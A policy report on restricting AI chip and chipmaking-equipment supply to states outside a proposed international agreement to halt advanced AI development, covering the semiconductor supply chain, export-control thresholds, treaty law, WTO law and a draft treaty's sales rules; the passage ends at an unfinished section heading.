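# Controlling chip supply to limit AI in states outside an international agreement

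## What is being controlled, and which states is the control aimed at?

In AI policy, controlling chip supply means denying a state the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, or the means of making them. The United States has done this to China since October 2022 through export controls, which require firms to get a government licence before shipping listed goods abroad. Some researchers now propose using the same controls against states that stay outside any future international agreement to restrain advanced AI.

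Controls on chip supply are aimed at states outside the agreement because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Those that don't, called non-party states, may lawfully do whatever the parties have given up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the nuclear record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and acquired them too.

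How much the parties should care about such holdouts depends on which danger they fear. Scher and colleagues fear artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and on that view a single system built anywhere defeats the agreement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also worries about weaker systems, since a model that can do AI research could help to build a dangerous successor. Barnett also thinks states will accept long restraint only if they are confident that their rivals accept it too, so a large programme outside the agreement would probably weaken support inside it. A government that doubts the superintelligence argument still has reasons to care, because cyberattacks and engineered pathogens cross borders, but it could tolerate some leakage.

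Nobody knows how soon developers outside an agreement would catch up. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. They guessed that if both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would reach the same point in a couple of years.

### Why chips

A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people, and in principle suppliers could try to withhold any of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper on policing research itself, discusses keeping algorithms and data secret but notes that non-proliferation in AI usually means chips. This is mostly because chips are harder to copy and move than a trained model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, and Barnett puts the weights of the top openly released models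 at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone who holds a copy can make another. Chips are made in a few factories and have to be shipped. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres for similar reasons, since the supply chain is narrow and a covert data centre may be hard to find.

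An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres. Most of that work consists of simple calculations that can run in parallel, which is why AI chips far outperform ordinary processors at it, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia is the largest seller. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, describes two core parts of an AI chip. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies mounted beside the logic die that feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy.

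Factories called fabs make these dies on silicon wafers. The most demanding step is lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer features in fewer steps than the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. DUV can approach the same density only through repeated passes over the same layer, which slows production and raises costs.

The line between AI chips and other advanced chips is blurred. In their draft, Scher and colleagues count the total computing power of a group of connected chips, whatever the maker calls them, rather than trying to draw that line sharply.

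### Measuring computing power

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a realistic figure for useful work is about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or $4 \times 10^{14}$.

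Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s at that speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

$$10{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is close to a real case. Meta trained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s, and got between 380 and 430 trillion useful operations per second from each. Newer chips have higher ratings, though developers do not always get the full benefit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records a steady 21% of peak on Nvidia's B300, which is rated at 2,250 trillion operations per second, so each chip performed about 470 trillion per second.

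The same arithmetic explains why frontier training (training the most capable current models) takes thousands of chips. One H100 would need some 2,700 years for the run above, and a thousand would need 1,000 days. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow roughly eightyfold over those 1,000 days. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take the 10,000 H100s of the example four years. So a state with few chips can still train models, but it has to train smaller ones or finish later.

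Denying a state chips limits its ability to train models more than its ability to run them. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a single cluster of a few. A state that steals a model or downloads an openly released one can therefore use it on hardware that export controls are unlikely to catch, though serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once would still take a great many chips.

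Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues instead define the unit by the H100's 16-bit rating. The choice seldom changes the ratio between two chips much, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's peak speed. A larger weakness is that the unit is based on rated speed and leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it tends to overrate chips from makers who lag in those areas.

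In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected that the largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, would reach about 1.1 million in July, enough to repeat the example run in under a day if all of its chips worked on it at the same efficiency. The example's 10,000 H100s are less than a thousandth of the world stock. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, around $500,000 for 16, they would cost a little over $300 million before buildings, networking and power. Plenty of governments could pay that, so their obstacle would be finding someone willing to sell.

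### What suppliers can withhold, and the alternative

Suppliers can refuse to sell a state finished chips. This immediately limits the growth of its computing power, but the state keeps the chips it already owns, which last for years.

They can also refuse to supply the tools and materials for making chips, such as lithography machines, wafers and, for a state that can make logic dies but not fast memory, HBM. This works slowly, since fabs that already have their equipment keep running, and it matters only for a state with some prospect of a chip industry. Finally, they can refuse fabrication as a service. Many chip firms own no fab and can't make their chips without a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Taiwan's TSMC as the leading foundry. Even Huawei, China's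 leading designer of AI chips, has depended on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI cites a teardown of its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The leverage comes from how few firms in the world can replace any of these suppliers.

All of this is supply-side non-proliferation, which reduces what a state can build. Demand-side non-proliferation reduces what the state wants to build, by persuading it of the risks, giving it a share in the benefits of AI, or removing a military motive with a security guarantee. Scher and colleagues rely on both. They expect most states to join once their governments understand the danger. They would also offer inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions where inducements fail.

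Withholding chips and offering inducements have different weaknesses. Withholding chips doesn't require the state's consent, which is why it is attractive against a state that has refused to sign. But it leaves the state's motive in place and may strengthen it, since a government that cannot buy chips has a new reason to make or smuggle them. Inducements can remove the motive, but governments change, and a state that received chips as a reward for joining keeps them if it leaves. One way to avoid this is to offer remote access, which lets a state use chips over a network while they stay in another country. Barnett recommends remote access over direct sales to small buyers because it keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can track.

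Denial and inducement also depend on each other. If the parties sell chips only to members, access to chips becomes a reason to join, but only while non-members cannot get chips any other way. Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" on this pattern in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

### Two coalitions

The difficulty of controlling chip supply depends on which states join the agreement. In a US–China coalition, the two countries lead the agreement together, and its members hold nearly all of the world's chipmaking capacity. Scher and colleagues design their treaty for this case. Barnett considers it plausible because the two states lead in both AI and world politics and could each bring their allies along, though these reasons would no longer hold if they went to war or if the world had more independent powers. The coalition would need those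 allies because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold much of the supply chain, and the US and China could not control it alone.

In an allied coalition, the United States and its allies agree among themselves and China stays outside. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Belfield sees the American export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, which relies on the cooperation of those same four suppliers. Scher and Thiergart allow that strong export controls, combined with very strong security around model weights, might let the United States do without an international agreement, at least in the short term, because it could then govern frontier AI through domestic law.

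The states left outside differ greatly between the two cases. Under a US–China coalition, most of them would start with little AI data-centre capacity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) reports that the United States had 67% of identified capacity in 2024 and that, on published plans, the ten largest national markets will hold 93% by 2030. Hardly any state outside that group could make its own AI chips soon.

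Under an allied coalition, the main non-party state is China, which has its own fabs, chip designers and frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. For a treaty, the comparison with the 10,000 H100s in the example is more relevant than the gap with Nvidia, and Huawei's output for one year is 88 times that number on paper, though about half of the units are a version designed for running models rather than training them. Scher and colleagues make the general point that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. China could also sell chips to other states that the allies refuse to supply.

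Nearly all the evidence on whether denial works comes from the American controls on China, which were not designed to enforce a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the controls are mainly concerned with what certain users in China and a few other states might do with AI chips. Washington extended the restrictions to more states mainly because it feared that chips sold there would reach the same Chinese users. China is therefore a denied state, meaning that suppliers refuse it controlled chips or tools, but it is not a non-party state, because there is no agreement for it to join. Nobody has offered China chips in return for accepting limits on AI, so its behaviour reveals little about how a state would respond to such an offer.

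China is the hardest case in most respects. It has a huge home market, many engineers and many trading partners through which goods can pass, and a smaller state would struggle to match its record of evasion or domestic production. But a small state could more easily exceed the fixed limit set by a treaty halting AI development than catch up with a moving frontier. The American controls aim to keep China behind such a frontier, so a few thousand smuggled chips make little difference. Under a treaty, a non-party state needs only enough chips to exceed the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which a hundred H100s, worth about $3 million, would reach in under ten months. A model trained with that much computation is not dangerous today, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already used about four times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit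 low because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations each year, and nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

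## Which steps in making AI chips can suppliers withhold?

A government that can't buy even a hundred H100s would have to make its own chips or pay someone to make them. Either way, it would need suppliers in half a dozen countries. Nvidia designed the H100 in California with American software. TSMC makes its logic die in Taiwan, using Dutch, American and Japanese machines and largely Japanese materials. Much of the memory comes from SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC packages the memory and logic together, and contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packages into servers.

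The table below lists the main suppliers at each step. The foundry shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and the memory shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), both for the second quarter of 2026. The estimates for Nvidia and for advanced wafers come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The last column is about a state that must do without all the listed firms, which is much harder than switching from one to another.

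| Step | Leading firms | Share | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM in 2025 | Moderate |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | These three dominate | Hard for new processes |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Hardest of all |
| Advanced DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon (Japan) | Mostly ASML | Very hard |
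| Other wafer tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Varies by type of tool | Hard |
| Materials | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Varies by material | Hard at the highest purity |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC: 72.5% of foundry revenue, about 90% of advanced capacity | Very hard |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | Very hard |
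| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all high-end AI chips | Hard |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan), Dell, Supermicro (US) | Spread over many firms | Easy |

### From design to the fab

Withholding chip designs would give suppliers little leverage, because anyone who has the design files can copy them and several firms already design chips that rival Nvidia's. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared each maker's fastest chips and found that AMD's best 2025 chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. They credit a good part of Nvidia's success to CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips.

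Design software is harder to do without, because an H100 die has 80 billion transistors and engineers need specialised programs to place and check them. An installed copy keeps running after the vendor cuts off support, but losing that support becomes serious when the designer moves to a new manufacturing process. The software has to model the new process in detail, and the vendor develops that model with the foundry.

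Suppliers have much more leverage once a design reaches the fab, where machines build up the die layer by layer over two or three months. They deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern, etch away the exposed parts and measure the result, in a sequence of many hundreds of steps. The printing determines how small the features can be.

### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

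The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one pass depends on the wavelength of its light:

$$\text{half-pitch} \approx k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else in the process. It can't go below 0.25, and 0.3 is a good value in production. At 0.3, the best DUV machines, which use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, reach a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Standard EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, reach about 12 nanometres.

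Light of such a short wavelength is hard to work with. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to run in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, ASML's source shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a hair, across a chamber every second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a strong one turns it into a plasma so hot that it emits EUV light. The mirrors carry dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, but each mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% ($0.7^{10}$) remains to expose the wafer. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, or the machine would print too few wafers to be worth buying. The wafer moves during exposure, and each layer of the chip has to line up with the one beneath it to within a nanometre or two.

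ASML relies on a few specialists for much of its EUV machines. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, Trumpf, also in Germany, makes the laser, and a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013 builds the light source. Nikon and Canon, which make DUV machines in Japan, gave up on EUV. A newcomer would have to reproduce the work of these suppliers as well as ASML's, for a market of a few dozen machines a year. ASML took thirteen years to get from a working prototype to a commercial product, according to *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. A newcomer might be quicker, since it would know that the approach works.

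Withholding EUV alone would leave a large gap, however. TSMC used DUV to make Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The A100's rated peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of the H100's. A hundred H100s would reach the draft treaty's training limit in under ten months, and at equal efficiency, about 320 A100s could do the same. To keep a state below a limit that low, suppliers would have to withhold the best DUV machines as well.

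A fab needs advanced tools for deposition, etching and inspection as well as the lithography machines made in the Netherlands. Each type of these other tools has only a few established makers, nearly all of them American or Japanese, so a tool embargo would need the support of the United States and Japan as much as that of the Netherlands. Fabs also use up materials, so if Japanese firms stopped supplying wafers and resists, production would end when stocks ran out. But the same materials go to many fabs that make ordinary chips, and someone would have to monitor all of those shipments. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that controlling equipment and materials would take significant effort, but they see no technological hurdle to tracking chips through manufacturers and distributors.

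### Fabrication, memory and packaging

Very few plants turn these tools and materials into AI chips. Notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, estimate that two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most of these chips. TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung began selling chips made with new 2-nanometre processes in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. These rivals may give Nvidia an alternative, but they hardly help a denied state, since any plausible coalition would include their home countries, the United States and South Korea.

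A foundry can easily refuse a customer it recognises, but it has difficulty recognising one that conceals itself by ordering through another company, because a modest order is a tiny share of TSMC's volume. Epoch AI's wafer estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 325,000 wafers a month from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in late 2025. A customer taking 1,000 a month would account for 0.3% of that.

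Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) joins eight or more thinned dies with thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the H100.

TSMC's packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that holds far denser connections than conventional packaging can. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

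Withholding memory and packaging would also do the least harm to the rest of a country's electronics industry. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only a tenth of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones and personal computers. Cutting a state off from advanced foundries would therefore also prevent it from having its own phone processors made, whereas cutting it off from HBM would affect little besides AI chips.

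Suppliers can currently refuse a customer at little cost to themselves, because supply is short and someone else will buy whatever a denied state would have bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found all three HBM makers effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes customers offering double the regular price for scarce inputs. Packaging is less tight than it was, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* describes the shortfall in CoWoS supply as narrowing from about 20% to 10% during 2026. An agreement to restrain AI could change suppliers' incentives. If its members stopped building ever larger systems, their demand would fall, and suppliers would have idle capacity and a reason to look for customers outside the agreement.

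Server assembly gives suppliers almost no leverage, since firms in many countries can fit finished chips into racks. Assembly matters mainly because assemblers often know which buyers received which chips.

### Servicing as leverage over tools already sold

Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. In an EUV machine, tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and in a DUV machine, the laser's gas chambers wear out. The maker's engineers replace these parts, recalibrate the machine and update its software. TrendForce reports that maintenance and upgrades brought ASML €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 30% of its revenue.

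Suppliers can therefore weaken a fab that they equipped years ago. Takshashila Institution argues that a ban on servicing would hurt China more than a ban on new DUV machines, because every machine already installed would begin to lose value. The United States has imposed part of such a ban. By August 2024, American toolmakers could no longer service their most advanced products in China, according to van Gerven's *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes looser rules for ASML, which may do basic maintenance but not upgrades that would improve performance much. The US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would tighten these rules, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* singles out its clause on servicing as critical. The Dutch government has rejected the bill,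 according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

It's unclear how quickly a fab would decline without lithography service. No government has cut off all such service to a large chip industry, so the prediction of rapid decay is based only on how the machines work. Chinese fabs kept making advanced chips after the American engineers left, which suggests that local staff and stockpiled parts can replace much of the outside service. A small state with a single fab and few specialists would probably cope less well. Control over servicing would also give the coalition leverage over a member that built a fab with the coalition's tools and then left the agreement.

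### Refusing chips compared with refusing tools

Suppose a state owns 1% of the world's AI computing capacity when suppliers stop selling it chips, and world capacity then grows 2.5 times a year. Two years later the state's share is

$$\frac{1\%}{2.5^2} = 0.16\%$$

Growth could be faster. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast of a tenfold rise in two years, which would cut the share to 0.1%. Either share would severely hamper a state trying to keep up with the leading developers.

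The share would fall more slowly if a treaty slowed the growth of computing elsewhere. Under a fixed limit, though, the number of working chips matters, and it falls only as chips wear out. Assuming a tenth of the chips failed each year, a stock of 10,000 would fall to about 5,900 after five years. Refusing chips therefore stops a state from growing past a limit, but takes a long time to bring a state that is already over the limit back below it.

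Withholding chipmaking equipment takes effect more slowly than withholding chips, but it prevents much more growth in chip supply. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, an AI chip lasts a few years, while a fab can supply new ones for many years. The notes therefore recommend tighter limits on selling chipmaking equipment than on selling chips, even between treaty members. IFP draws a similar distinction in American policy toward China, recommending chip controls for the short term and a ban on selling DUV immersion machines to China for the long term.

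A small fab illustrates the difference. Assume that it processes 1,000 wafers a month, each 300 millimetres across, and makes dies the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres. About 60 of these fit on a wafer. Epoch AI gives yields of 50–85% for advanced processes, with large dies at the lower end, so assume that half of the dies work, or 30 per wafer:

$$1{,}000\ \text{wafers} \times 12\ \text{months} \times 30\ \text{dies} = 360{,}000\ \text{dies a year}$$

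If each die matched the one in an H100, the fab would make enough dies for the earlier example's 10,000-chip cluster about every ten days. Over a decade it would make 3.6 million dies, equal to about a quarter of the world's stock at the start of 2026, measured in H100-equivalents.

A newcomer would almost certainly get much less out of such a fab. Its yield might stay well below half for years, and without EUV its dies would be slower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C contains two logic dies, so if the fab's dies were as good as the 910C's, 360,000 of them would make 180,000 chips, equivalent to 108,000 H100s. That is still more than ten times the cluster in the example.

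Memory might run short before logic dies do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that logic capacity would stop limiting Huawei's output. An H100 uses five HBM stacks, so 360,000 such chips need 1.8 million stacks a year, and a state that can't make them has to stockpile or smuggle them. Stockpiles can last for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month American restrictions took effect. That would supply the example fab for nearly four years, though at about $200 each the stacks were probably an older, slower type.

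The volume of packaging needed would be a smaller obstacle. Between 25 and 30 packages of this size fit on one interposer wafer, so the fab would need at most 1,200 such wafers a month, less than 2% of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025. The state would still have to learn the process or find a firm willing to do the work.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that no state could build a fab for frontier AI chips in secret today, because such a plant is too large and complex. They expect this to hold for the coming years, and to weaken as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls and simpler fabs become good enough.

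### Which chips count as controlled?

To withhold AI chips, governments have to define them. American rules do this mainly through total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MAC} \times b$$

MAC is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each operation is a multiplication and an addition. The H100's figure of 989 trillion operations per second already includes both, so its TPP is $989 \times 16$, or about 15,800. Since speed usually doubles when $b$ halves, TPP stays about the same whichever length the maker advertises.

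As Del Sozzo and colleagues recount, the October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic speed but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell them to China until a 2023 revision of the rule banned them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for much of the lost link speed.

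The 2023 revision dropped the test of link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without the density test, a maker could split a large chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The strictest category now covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both categories, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

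These measures leave out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast a trained model generates text. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it reads 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* rates it 20% faster at running models. A separate American limit covers memory bandwidth density, the speed of a memory stack divided by the area of its package. It restricts HBM above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and a typical HBM3 stack has nearly 7. The limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a logic die. China can't buy the HBM3e in Nvidia's H200 separately, as CFR points out, but it can get it inside the chip whenever Washington permits sales of the H200.

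The US has both tightened and loosened its limits on AI chip exports to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 chips it could not sell. In December it agreed to let approved customers buy the much faster H200, with a 25% fee going to the US government. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip it could export before this change, and 3.54 times after it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimated that the sales allowed under the January 2026 rule would provide about twice the computing power that Chinese fabs were likely to produce that year.

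Slower chips make the largest training runs more expensive and harder to organise, but they would not keep a state below a low treaty limit. About 670 H20s could do the work of 100 H100s, going by rated speed. Suppliers enforcing such a limit would also have to count chips below today's thresholds.

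## How do treaty proposals use chip supply against states that stay outside?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty does not create "either obligations or rights for a third State without ...". A third state is one that is not a party to the treaty, and under Article 35 it takes on an obligation only if it accepts it in writing. The parties can still agree to limit their own exports, and the proposals for using chip supply all rely on this. Under these proposals, supplier states would stop selling chips to states outside the agreement, which requires nothing from those states.

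The rule on consent also matters for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. In a US–China coalition, China would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a signatory, since it claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

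The United Nations Security Council can bind a state that refuses to sign a treaty, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after the nuclear test of 2006, although North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty by then. A US–China coalition could ask for a similar resolution against a non-party state, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. An allied coalition could not get one against China, which also has a veto.

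### Export bans and trade law

An export ban might still breach trade law if the supplier and the buyer both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members from banning exports to one another. China challenged the American chip controls in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, and alleging breaches of several provisions of GATT and other trade agreements (Jaffe 2026).

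The American defence rests on GATT's security exception, Article XXI. According to *The Concept of National Security*, the article allows a member to withhold information for security reasons, to take measures to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, and to carry out its obligations under the UN Charter. The second part applies only to trade in fissionable materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and "war or other emergency in international relations". Since AI chips have no exception of their own, as uranium does, suppliers would have to argue that chips are military supplies or that there is an emergency. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* examines the unsettled question of how far the clause on military supplies covers goods with both civilian and military uses.

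The United States regards the security exception as "self-judging", according to *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy*, meaning that each state decides for itself when its security is at stake. WTO panels have disagreed. In a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, described in *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, the panel reviewed the American security defence and rejected it because the United States had not shown that the situation was an emergency in international relations. Kim (2025), writing about American subsidies for chipmakers, concludes that panels have confined the exception to war or a complete break in relations. On that interpretation, the treaty's parties would struggle to defend a ban on chip sales to a peaceful state that had merely declined to sign. They could argue that an attempt to build superintelligence is itself an emergency, but no panel has considered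 this.

Even so, trade law is unlikely to stop a determined coalition. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can stall the ruling by appealing. The final remedy is retaliation, and a small state can do little damage to the American or Chinese economy. A Security Council resolution would also resolve the trade-law question, since Article XXI allows members to carry out their UN Charter obligations. The greater harm to the coalition would probably be diplomatic, because a state cut off from chips could present itself as the victim of an unlawful embargo.

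### The strictest proposal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed rules on sales to non-party states. Its Article I reserves the ownership of potentially dangerous AI chips and chip factories to the parties. A non-party state has no duty to obey that article, so its practical effect depends on Article VI, which regulates what the parties sell. A new agency called the Coalition Technical Body would track and authorise their sales of AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules differ by product and buyer:

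| Product | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party state |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

A presumption is a default answer, which the agency could depart from in a particular case. The last row of the table covers far more goods than the American controls on AI chips. The draft defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or better. TSMC began mass-producing such chips in 2011, and many phones, cars and internet routers now contain them. Applied strictly, the rule would let the coalition cut off much of a non-party state's electronics industry. This would put far more pressure on its government than losing AI chips alone, but it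 would also hurt consumers and exporters would lose a lot of business, so the parties might be reluctant to enforce it.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking tools than about chips because Scher and colleagues fear that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, keeping its fabs. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, would therefore assess the risk of diversion or withdrawal before each sale of tools. Either country could block a sale, so as the text stands, the United States could stop a Chinese fab from buying tools, and China could stop TSMC from buying them if Taiwan accepted the treaty's terms. This would tend to keep chipmaking where it is now, which favours the United States and its allies, so China might well demand something in return.

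A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them. The limits on tool sales are a safeguard in case these promises fail, because a departing state could not keep tools it had never received.

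Non-party states could still rent chips located in the parties' territory, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. The draft leaves open the option to ban these rentals, and to ban the use of AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model without having a copy of it.

If a state obtained chips anyway and began dangerous work, the parties could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the Security Council. Article XII would allow them, as a last resort, to sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a non-party state could become a target by training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. The parties would promise not to treat these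 attacks on one another as aggression, but a non-party state would not have promised this and might strike back. It is doubtful that the right of self-defence in the UN Charter covers a strike on a data centre that has not yet harmed anyone. Withholding chips is valuable to the parties in large part because they would less often have to decide whether to attack.

### Proposals that trade access for regulation

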